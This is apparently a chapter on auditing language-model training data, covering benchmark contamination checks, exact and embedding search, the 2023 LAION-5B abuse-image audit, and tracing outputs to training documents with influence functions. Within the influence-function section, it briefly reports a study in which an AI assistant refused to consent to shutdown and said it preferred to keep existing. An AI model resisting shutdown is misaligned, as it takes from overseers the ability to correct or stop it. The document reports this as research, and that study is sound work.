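They took the 50-character string starting at each word of a test item and searched the corpus for all of these strings. They called the item "clean" if fewer than 20% of its strings appeared in the corpus, "dirty" if 80% or more did, and "suspicious" if the share was in between. They normally searched for the question, because answers are often a single letter or number, but for reading tests they searched for the passage.

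The table shows the percentage of dirty items, from Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. The last three columns are Common Crawl snapshots from 2025.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
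| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 74.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

GSM8K's contamination rate rose from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May, then fell to 7.3% in June. The most likely explanation is that the May crawl picked up a few pages that reproduce most of the test. A single page can therefore contaminate a whole benchmark, so an auditor needs to know which snapshots a developer used. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even a high rate like 40% is only 12 of them, and the exams are published online.

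SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so the matches behind its 40.1% may show only that the corpus contains the Wikipedia articles, not the test questions.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the dirty items by what the matching document contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, 2.1% with the answer in other words, and 10.9% with no answer. Another 1% were false positives, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appears in an unrelated dialogue. In the January crawl, only 58% had the answer in the same form and 30.2% had no answer. The no-answer figures may be too high, because the model was given only about 850 characters around the match and the answer could have been further away.

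The published rates also leave out suspicious items. In the June crawl, HumanEval had no dirty items, but 77 of its 164 problems were suspicious. Some of those may be altered copies, and some may share stock phrases with other programming exercises.

Xu and colleagues conclude that many reported scores may overestimate what models can do. But they did not test any models, and developers may remove the test items from a crawl before training on it. To measure the effect on scores, a developer could compare a model's results on dirty and clean items of similar difficulty.

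### When exact matching misleads

Changing a single character in a copied passage can prevent exact matching from detecting the copy. For example, a 40-word question averaging six characters per word, including spaces, yields 32 strings of 50 characters. If a website copies the question but changes one word in the middle, the nine strings that include that word no longer match. The score falls from 100% to 23/32, or 72%, and the question is labelled suspicious instead of dirty. A change in capitalisation or a missing comma has the same effect, because infini-gram mini's matching is case-sensitive and includes punctuation. Applying the same clean-up to the corpus before indexing and to the queries, such as converting all text to lower case, prevents many of these misses.

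Infini-gram can also miss occurrences of a phrase that come right after an opening bracket or quotation mark. It matches whole tokens, and a token at the start of a word usually includes the space before it, but there is no space in these cases. Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by indexing raw bytes.

Cleaning up the text does not help exact matching find paraphrases or translations. A French page that recommends "un oignon dans la chaussette" shares almost no long strings with an English page that gives the same advice. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a tool that also accepts words of similar meaning, flagged 36 test items that exact matching had not. A count of zero exact matches does not limit how many paraphrased or translated copies of a test item the training data may contain.

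Short strings have the opposite problem, since they match by chance. Liu and colleagues compared held-out text from the Pile with 360 billion tokens of its training text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily. For the median token, the six tokens before it already occurred in the same order somewhere in the training text. A six-token match is therefore no evidence of copying. Marone and Van Durme measured how often strings of different lengths recur within a large part of the Pile:

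| Length of string | Share that also occur elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 10 characters | 79% |
| 25 characters | 7.5% |
| 50 characters | 1.6% |

This is a good argument for searching with strings of about 50 characters, although long names, legal formulas and famous quotations will still match.

An index can also be out of date if a developer filters the corpus after it is indexed. Versions can get mixed up too. According to Infini-gram's *CHANGELOG*, the service added version 1.7 of the Dolma corpus in June 2024 and planned to retire the full index of version 1.6 nine days later. An auditor who searched the new index to check a model trained on the old version would get counts for the wrong corpus. Infini-News, a search service for archived news, guards against version mix-ups by starting only when its index and document records identify the same corpus release.

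An auditor can count strings in a filtered corpus without reindexing all of it if the developer supplies the removed documents. The auditor indexes only those documents and subtracts their counts from the original ones. This works for infini-gram as long as both indexes use the same tokenization.

### Choosing an index

| Index | Size relative to text | Best for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
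| Word index | 1.3 to 2.8 times | Topics, and wording that varies | Slower on long phrases |
| Suffix array | About 2 times | Fast, exact counts of any phrase | Disk space |
| FM-index | 0.44 times | Exact counts in very large corpora | Slow on long queries, no AND |
| Bloom filter | 0.03 times | Yes-or-no checks, private corpora | No counts and no context |

A word index is best for an auditor who knows the topic but not the wording. If the auditor knows the exact wording, a suffix array is better when there is disk space for about twice the size of the text, and an FM-index is better when there isn't. A Bloom filter makes sense when the developer will not release the corpus, or when the auditor only needs a quick check to pick out texts for closer study.

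The number of queries also matters. Checking 1,000 test items with 32 strings each takes 32,000 searches. Infini-gram mini averaged 1.7 seconds for a 50-character string on DCLM-baseline, so running all the searches one after another would take about 15 hours, compared with 11 minutes at infini-gram's 20 milliseconds per search. Fifteen hours is acceptable for a single audit, but a service that checks every answer a model gives would need the suffix array or a filter.

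## Finding paraphrases and images by similarity

Similarity search can match "put an onion in your sock" with "a slice of raw bulb inside the stocking", although the two phrases share no important words. A model called an encoder turns every passage in the corpus, and then the query, into an embedding. The search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

### Comparing embeddings

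Encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and pushes unrelated texts apart. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b),

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Most encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so only the sum on top is left to compute.

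Suppose an encoder used two numbers instead of hundreds and gave the query "onion in sock for fever" the embedding (0.6, 0.8).

| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| French page recommending the remedy | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| English page debunking it | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| Recipe for onion soup | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |

These numbers are invented, but real results often look like this. The search finds the French page but ranks the debunking page just behind it, because cosine similarity, like BM25, mostly reflects a passage's topic rather than its stance.

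A similarity search always returns the nearest passages, even if none is relevant, whereas an exact-string search can return nothing. To count relevant passages, the auditor has to pick a cutoff score, and the only good way to do that is to read passages that score on either side of it. A cutoff that works for one encoder is unlikely to work for another.

### The cost of embedding a corpus

A corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens contains 2.8 billion passages of 500 tokens. At 768 numbers per embedding and 2 bytes per number, the embeddings take up

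2.8 × 10⁹ × 768 × 2 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹² bytes,

or 4.3 terabytes. That is less than half the size of infini-gram's exact-string index for a corpus of the same length. The larger expense is running the encoder on every passage, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. DistilBERT, a small encoder with 66 million weights, would need about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in three weeks. An encoder with 4 billion weights would keep the same processor busy for three and a half years, or a hundred such processors for about two weeks. Switching to a better encoder later means doing all of this again.

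Shorter passages make small details easier to find, but their embeddings take up more storage. One sentence about onions has little effect on the embedding of a 500-token page about home remedies. Cutting the corpus into 100-token passages would help, but the embeddings would take up 21.5 terabytes.

### What approximate indexes lose

Comparing a query with every embedding means reading all 4.3 terabytes, which takes about 14 minutes at a disk speed of 5 gigabytes per second. Approximate nearest-neighbour indexes are much faster because they skip most of the comparisons or simplify them.

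A clustering index sorts the embeddings into groups of neighbours in advance. With 100,000 groups, each holds about 28,000 of the 2.8 billion embeddings. The program compares the query with the centre of each group, then searches only the nearest 50 groups, or 0.05% of the corpus. It misses any close neighbour that lies just across a border, in a group it did not search.

A graph index links each embedding to a few dozen of its neighbours. A search starts somewhere in the graph and keeps moving to a linked embedding that is closer to the query, until none is closer. In practice, it follows several promising paths at once. The search can miss a cluster of relevant passages that has few links to the rest of the graph. At 32 links per embedding and 4 bytes per link, the links would also add about 360 gigabytes to the index.

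Compressing the embeddings speeds up each comparison. Product quantization, a common method, could cut a 768-number embedding into 96 pieces of 8 numbers and replace each piece with the most similar of 256 stored patterns. Each piece then needs only one byte, so the collection shrinks from 4.3 terabytes to about 270 gigabytes. Distances become approximate, so passages with nearly equal scores can swap ranks. If the original embeddings are still on disk, the program can use them to rescore the best few thousand candidates.

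Large systems often combine these methods. To measure how much the index misses, an auditor can compare a few hundred queries against every embedding and check how many of the true nearest neighbours the index also returns. This takes only one pass through the data. Papers on these indexes call this share "recall". *LEMUR* (2026), for example, measures how many of the 100 best-scoring documents are among an index's candidates. Recall in this sense differs from the share of relevant documents found. If the nearest neighbours include 60% of the relevant passages and the index returns a typical 95% of those neighbours, the auditor finds about 57% of the relevant passages.

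### Exact-string search with flexible words

Sometimes an auditor wants near-copies of a sentence rather than everything on the same subject. *SoftMatcha 2*, a tool presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, matches words in order, as an exact-string search does, but lets each word match others with similar embeddings. It also finds matches with a word added or missing.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. If each word in a ten-word query had ten acceptable substitutes, the program would have to look up ten billion phrases. Almost none of them occur in the corpus, and the program uses this fact to discard them early. For "olympics gold medal", it works as follows:

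1. It lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus.
2. It extends each of these with words similar to "gold" and looks up the resulting phrases in a suffix array, the sorted list behind exact-string search. It drops the phrases that never occur.
3. It extends the remaining phrases with words similar to "medal" and checks again.

Dropping a phrase early is safe because a longer phrase cannot occur if its opening words don't. With this and two other shortcuts, each extra word in the query multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.2 without them. Five extra words therefore multiply the lookups by about 64 instead of 3,700.

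The score for a match depends mostly on its worst-matching word. If cᵢ is the cosine between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of the match, the score is

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

The word cosines for "gold medal" and "bronze medals" are 0.63 and 0.85, which give a score of 0.62. A plain average would give 0.74 and partly hide the change from gold to bronze.

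On 1.4 trillion tokens, half of all searches took under 0.09 seconds and 95% took under 0.28 seconds. Looser searches are slower. When the team asked for 80 results and lowered the minimum score from 0.45 to 0.2, the slowest 5% took more than 5.7 seconds. The index took 54 hours to build and uses 21.6 terabytes, including the text.

The team used the tool to look for test questions in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They took every 10-token stretch of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks and flagged a question if at least 80% of its stretches had a match scoring 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 questions. The flexible search flagged 36 that exact matching missed, and the team confirmed 29 of them by reading them. Eighteen were small rewordings, some as small as an added comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. For example, one question from the MATH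 benchmark gives the sum and difference of two numbers and asks for the larger. The corpus contains the same problem with other numbers, followed by its solution.

Confirmed contamination rose by only about 9%, but this doesn't show that paraphrases are rare. The tool compares word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and will miss a restructured question. In another test, GPT-5.4 rewrote 400 sentences taken from 10,000 documents, and each search method was used to find the source of each rewritten sentence. *SoftMatcha 2* ranked the right document first 84% of the time, barely better than the 83% for BM25, an ordinary keyword search. Exact matching ranked it first 66% of the time.

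Word embeddings also tend to place opposites close together, because opposites appear in similar sentences. A German search for "I love books, but" returned "I hate books". A French search for "je mange de la viande" ("I eat meat") scored a phrase meaning "does not eat meat" higher (70%) than "je consomme de la viande" ("I consume meat", 63%). An auditor who counts similar passages as support for a claim will therefore include some that deny it.

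### How many combinations an embedding can return

Embeddings have a fixed length, however many documents there are, and this limits what they can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a version of this limit. Suppose that for every possible group of k documents out of n, some query should return exactly that group, with each document in it scoring at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. If the embeddings have length 1 and contain d numbers, this is possible only if

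number of groups ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

In the proof, each group needs its own query embedding. For any two groups, there are documents A and B such that the first group's query must score A well above B, and the second group's query must do the reverse. The two query embeddings must therefore be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart can fit on a d-dimensional sphere.

For a billion documents and a score gap of 0.2, the theorem implies that an embedding needs at least 17 numbers for groups of 2, 81 for groups of 10, 713 for groups of 100 and 6,177 for groups of 1,000. The last figure exceeds the length of any embedding in common use, and Weller and colleagues present such figures as evidence of a practical limit.

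This conclusion is too strong. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that embeddings of 2k numbers are enough for a corpus of any size if no score gap is required, although Weller and colleagues point out that this can take unlimited numerical precision. When a gap is required, Wang and colleagues find that it cannot exceed about 1/√k in a large corpus, however long the embeddings are. This limit is 0.1 for groups of 100, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible for groups of 100 or 1,000, and the figures of 713 and 6,177 are not a guide to how long embeddings should be. For groups of up to 25, where a gap of 0.2 is within the limit, the theorem requires fewer than 200 numbers, so it does not rule out an ordinary embedding of 768.

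*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the length needed for a gap close to the largest possible grows in proportion to k × log(n/k), where n is the number of documents and k is the group size. For groups of 10, going from a million documents to a billion increases the required length by only about 60%.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, whose results are more worrying than the theorem. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing dozens of things the person likes. The 1,000 queries are questions such as "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two correct profiles. The correct profiles all belong to the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every pair of them. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

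| Method | Recall in top 100 (50,000 profiles) | Recall in top 2 (46 profiles) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one embedding per token) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The last three methods use one embedding per document, and Promptriever was the best of the six such models tested. Keyword search (BM25) does well because the word in the query appears in both correct profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then scored lower than most of the embedding models.

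Embedding length does not explain these failures. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that five numbers per embedding would be enough in principle for LIMIT. They attribute the failures to LIMIT's documents, which are long lists of unrelated items that encoders rarely see in training. Studies disagree about how much extra training helps. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on similar examples and raised recall in the top 10 from almost zero to 2.8%. S and colleagues raised it from about 1% to 40%, but their encoder then did much worse on an ordinary web-search test.

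Corpus size also matters, because each added document could outrank the right answer even if it is irrelevant. If an irrelevant passage has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a test with 50,000 passages will almost never show the problem, but in a corpus of 2.8 billion, about 2,800 passages would rank above the right one. S and colleagues found a milder effect when they added a million web passages to SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts, and recall in the top 10 fell by roughly 20%. An encoder's benchmark scores may therefore not hold for a whole training corpus.

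Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested whether the weakness lies in the document embeddings or the query embeddings. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the correct answers to compute the best query embedding they could find for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal queries found at least 95% of the relevant documents, while real encoders rarely found more than half. This suggests that the query side is the main problem, but even random document embeddings would do well on this test. With 50,000 random embeddings of 768 numbers, the sum of any two has a cosine of about 0.7 with each of them and below 0.2 with nearly all the rest, so it works as a perfect query for that pair. The experiment therefore shows that the document embeddings are far enough apart to be retrieved, but not that they capture what a searcher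 cares about.

An auditor who has found some relevant passages can partly avoid the problem by using their embeddings, or the average of several, as queries. Describing the subject in different ways also helps, because *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that common encoders have blind spots for particular people, places and other entities.

Keeping a separate embedding for each token makes search more accurate. The program finds the document's best match for each query token and adds up the scores. Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some sets of documents, single embeddings would have to be exponentially longer to produce the same rankings. But separate embeddings take much more storage. Even at 128 numbers per token, 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 360 terabytes before compression, over 80 times as much as one 768-number embedding per passage. Combining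 similarity search with keyword search is more practical, and Weller and colleagues recommend it, according to VentureBeat.

### Looking up images with text

Similarity search can match text with images if both have embeddings in the same space. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for text and another for images. OpenAI trained the encoders on hundreds of millions of captioned images to give each image an embedding close to its caption's. A search for "a red bicycle in the snow" embeds the phrase and returns the images with the closest embeddings, whether or not their captions mention a bicycle.

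The German nonprofit LAION used CLIP to build LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. It kept an English pair only if the cosine between image and caption was above 0.28, and used 0.26 for other languages. These cutoffs are far below the cosines that similar texts usually have, so an auditor cannot reuse a cutoff from text search. Because the pairs were filtered with CLIP, CLIP searches probably look more accurate on LAION-5B than they would on unfiltered web images.

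LAION published a search index along with the links. Each image's embedding has 768 numbers of 2 bytes each, so embeddings for the whole collection take up about 9 terabytes, and outsiders could search it without downloading billions of images. They could also use tags from a classifier that estimated whether each image was unsafe. LAION warned that the collection was uncurated and that harmful images might remain even among those tagged as safe.

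The warning was justified, because in 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues had already found pornography, racist slurs and images of rape in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection.

### The 2023 audit of LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so the usual way of measuring precision, reading a random sample of the results, was not an option. The procedure in Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied on other checks:

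1. LAION's safety tags narrowed the collection down to the images most likely to be illegal.
2. Hash matching compared these images with lists of known abuse images held by child-protection organisations. The main tool, PhotoDNA, uses a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. Nobody has to view the image.
3. Neighbour search started from the embeddings of the matched images and listed the images closest to them, which could include altered copies and material that was not on any list.
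4. A classifier built to recognise abuse imagery sorted these candidates.
5. Outside organisations with the legal authority to examine such material confirmed matches where they could.

Hash matching makes very few false matches, but it finds only images that someone has already reported. Neighbour search can find unreported images, but it also returns legal images that look similar, so its results depend much more on the classifier and on outside confirmation.

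The audit found more than 3,000 suspected instances, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. These are minimum figures because the researchers checked only a subset of the files, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes. Some links had probably also stopped working by then, so the researchers couldn't check those images even if a developer had downloaded them years earlier.

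The counts are strong evidence that the material was in the collection. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group also said the material was probably affecting what image generators could produce. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the material's influence on the generators rather than its presence in the collection.

LAION took its datasets offline and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and compared the collection with their lists of link and image hashes. It removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. LAION describes the result as cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM, but matching against lists cannot find an image that is on none of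 them. The release also does not affect copies people had already downloaded or models they had already trained.

Researchers can now search LAION's images using the cleaned collection, which comes in a "research" version and a more heavily filtered "research-safe" version. LAION requires users to agree to share their contact information before downloading the English research-safe list from the sharing site Hugging Face. An auditor starting on any other web-scale image collection should arrange hash matching with a child-protection organisation before downloading the images or building a search page, because even an ordinary text query can return illegal images.

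## Tracing an output to training documents

An auditor may start from something a model wrote rather than from a topic. If a model recommends putting an onion in a sock to treat a fever, the auditor will want to know which training documents that advice came from. The auditor can search for documents that share wording with the answer, or use attribution to estimate which documents made the model more likely to give it. The two methods often return different documents.

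### Matching an answer word for word

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the first system to check a model's answers against its full multi-trillion-token corpus while the user waits. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data. The corpus behind one of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, holds 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. For each answer, the program goes through five steps:

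1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the corpus and is not part of a longer such stretch. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence or line, or cut a word in half.
2. It keeps the rarest stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to 10 documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
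5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query.

Trying every possible stretch of the answer would make step 1 slow, so for each starting word the program looks up the whole rest of the answer in infini-gram's suffix array. That text is rarely in the corpus, but the program can find where it would fall in the alphabetical order. One of the two rows on either side of that position shares the longest possible opening with it. In the nine-row array from the section on exact strings, "an onion a week" would fall between "an onion a night" and "day or an onion a night", so the longest match is "an onion a".

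In step 2, the program multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give a product of 10⁻⁸, while two that each make up 0.001% give 10⁻¹⁰, so the shorter stretch ranks as rarer. When Liu and colleagues switched from keeping the longest stretches to using this measure, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 49% to 53%.

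The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds across 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the results from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five 1.50, and 63% of top documents scored at least 2, meaning they were on the right topic. These ratings may be slightly too high because the team also used GPT-4o as the judge when tuning the system. A human expert who rated an earlier version mostly agreed with GPT-4o but gave somewhat higher scores.

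Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. The warning is well founded. They report that the matched stretches average 10.4 tokens, and many phrases of that length are common. Even a distinctive match may have had no effect on the answer, since the model could have learned the same thing from hundreds of pages that word it differently.

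The matches also favour documents written in the style of the answer. Data from the later rounds of training that turn the model into an assistant make up 0.03% of the tokens but supply 2.4% of the retrieved documents. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral reasoning in six languages. It reports that later-stage data had a larger share of the matches for languages other than English, but that this may reflect how the model phrases moral arguments rather than where it learned them. The blogger Simon Willison noted that OLMoTrace now also covers a newer model, Olmo 3.

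### How influence functions work

Most attribution methods build on influence functions, a technique from classical statistics that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought to modern machine learning. An influence function estimates how much the loss on an output would change if one training document had slightly more weight in training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the output, so a lower loss means a more likely output.

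Let L(z) be the loss on a training document z, and L(q) the loss on the output q that the auditor wants to trace. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is a list with one number per weight, which gives the slope of the loss as that weight increases. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. At the end of training, the average loss over all n documents is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero.
2. Adding ε × L(z) to that average, for some tiny ε, makes document z count slightly more. The minimum shifts, and the model's weights have to change by a small amount Δ to reach it.
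3. After this change, the gradient of the original average is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope changes as each weight changes.
4. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero, so HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
5. Multiplying each weight's change by the matching slope in ∇L(q), and adding up the results, gives the change in the loss on the output.

The result is

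change in L(q) ≈ −ε × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The document's influence score is ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). With this sign, a positive score means that the model should be less confident in the output without the document, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes. Removing one document of n amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted rise in loss is the score divided by n.

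The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the corpus. Suppose a model has two weights, the output's gradient is (1, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5. Then H⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 2.

| | Gradient | Score without H⁻¹ | Score with H⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Document B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Document B has more effect than document A, although A pulls harder. The other documents keep the weight that A pulls on from moving much, because changing it would sharply raise their loss, but they hardly constrain the weight that B pulls on.

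Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

Large language models don't meet the formula's assumptions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) explains that the derivation needs a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, like a bowl. The loss of a deep network has many dips, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of one. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) accept that the scores poorly match the results of retraining without the document, and instead interpret them as estimates of how the finished model would respond to a small nudge that keeps it close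 to its present state. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it appears of how the model would have turned out without the document.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. They compute H⁻¹∇L(q) once by repeated approximation, then multiply the result by each document's gradient.

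Even this is slow for large models, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 256 trillion entries. The two tables together have 32 million. This allowed the team to study models with up to 52 billion weights.

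Other methods reduce computing requirements further by using rougher approximations. Some compress each gradient with a random projection, which mixes billions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. Some leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) lists others that compute gradients only for a small set of add-on weights. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead adjusts the model in two opposite directions for a given output and ranks the training documents by how much their loss differs between the two versions. *dattri-LLM* (2026) provides a library for attribution on large models, so auditors don't have to write such methods from scratch.

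Computing a document's gradient still takes about as much compute as training on that document, so covering the whole corpus takes roughly as much as one pass of training. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of their training corpus.

The computation can be worthwhile because it can find influential texts that a word-for-word search would miss. In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top texts shared few words with the answer. The most influential was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death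 in a desert. However, the refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from the model before fine-tuning.

Influence was also typically spread over many texts, so even a correct list of the top ten documents explains only part of an output. Surprisingly, influence fell almost to zero when a document had the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and answer, whereas BM25 ignores word order.

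### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4 (160 billion tokens with their tokenizer) and scored all 365 million passages in this pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, scales down the parts of each gradient that are large for most passages, compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers and compares gradients by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity keeps long passages with large gradients from dominating the results.

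The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, more than 100 times the size of the text. At the same rate per document, gradients for the OLMo corpus would take up about 750 terabytes, while OLMoTrace uses 40 terabytes of disk.

The team traced 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. For each fact, they used another language model to check whether any of the top 10 passages stated it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages separately and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

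| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Text embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| Gradient product without the cosine or Hessian | 1.5% | 0.04 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was much better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. On a smaller collection, sentences already marked as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the passages TrackStar retrieved, so poor examples from BM25 don't fully explain TrackStar's advantage.

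The one-step test favours gradient methods, because their scores estimate something very close to the effect of a small extra training step. The test cannot show how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without those passages. Chang and colleagues chose it because retraining was too expensive.

One TrackStar example shows how different the two kinds of passage can be. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after" and the answer "Walt Disney", a keyword search for the names would return pages about Disney and his park. TrackStar's top passage, out of 365 million, was about Gerlaw City, "named after Robert Gerlaw". The passage never mentions Disney, and its longest word-for-word match with the prompt and answer is "is named after", which is too common to be useful in a search.

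The likely explanation is that the passage strengthens a pattern: a place's name often contains the surname of the person it honours. A model that has learned this pattern can infer "Disney" from "Disneyland" without remembering any page about the park. An auditor could test this explanation with names that break the pattern, such as Queensland, which honours Queen Victoria. If the model does well on places like Gerlaw City but badly on places like Queensland, it probably relies on the pattern.

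In this example, the Disney page is evidence that the corpus contains the fact, and the Gerlaw page is evidence that text like it pushes the model toward the answer. Neither shows that removing the page would change the answer.

Some odd results have no such explanation. For the prompt asking where Cadillac was formed, TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about games and comics. Chang and colleagues consider some results to be noise, which is a good reason to read more than the top passage. They also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer.

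### What later benchmarks found

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether keyword search or gradients are better at finding the documents behind a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why the results differ by training a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. The model could not have learned these facts anywhere else, so the right documents were known in advance. One set of facts was about made-up functions that always return the same value.

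With one document per fact, a gradient method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, its recall fell below 10%, and EK-FAC's recall fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

Yu and colleagues identified two causes. A document's score combines all its tokens, but only a few of them carry the fact, so the rest drown them out. The usual loss also plays down exactly the tokens that the model has learned best. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

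gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p)).

When a model assigns a token probability p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth of what the log-odds loss would give. The remedy is to use the log-odds loss and count only each document's 10 highest-scoring tokens. In one setting, a plain gradient product had 1% recall. Recall rose to 30% with the top tokens alone, 35% with the log-odds loss alone and 100% with both. The improvement is impressive, but the tests used fine-tuning and single-token answers, and an auditor of a real corpus would not know how many tokens to keep.

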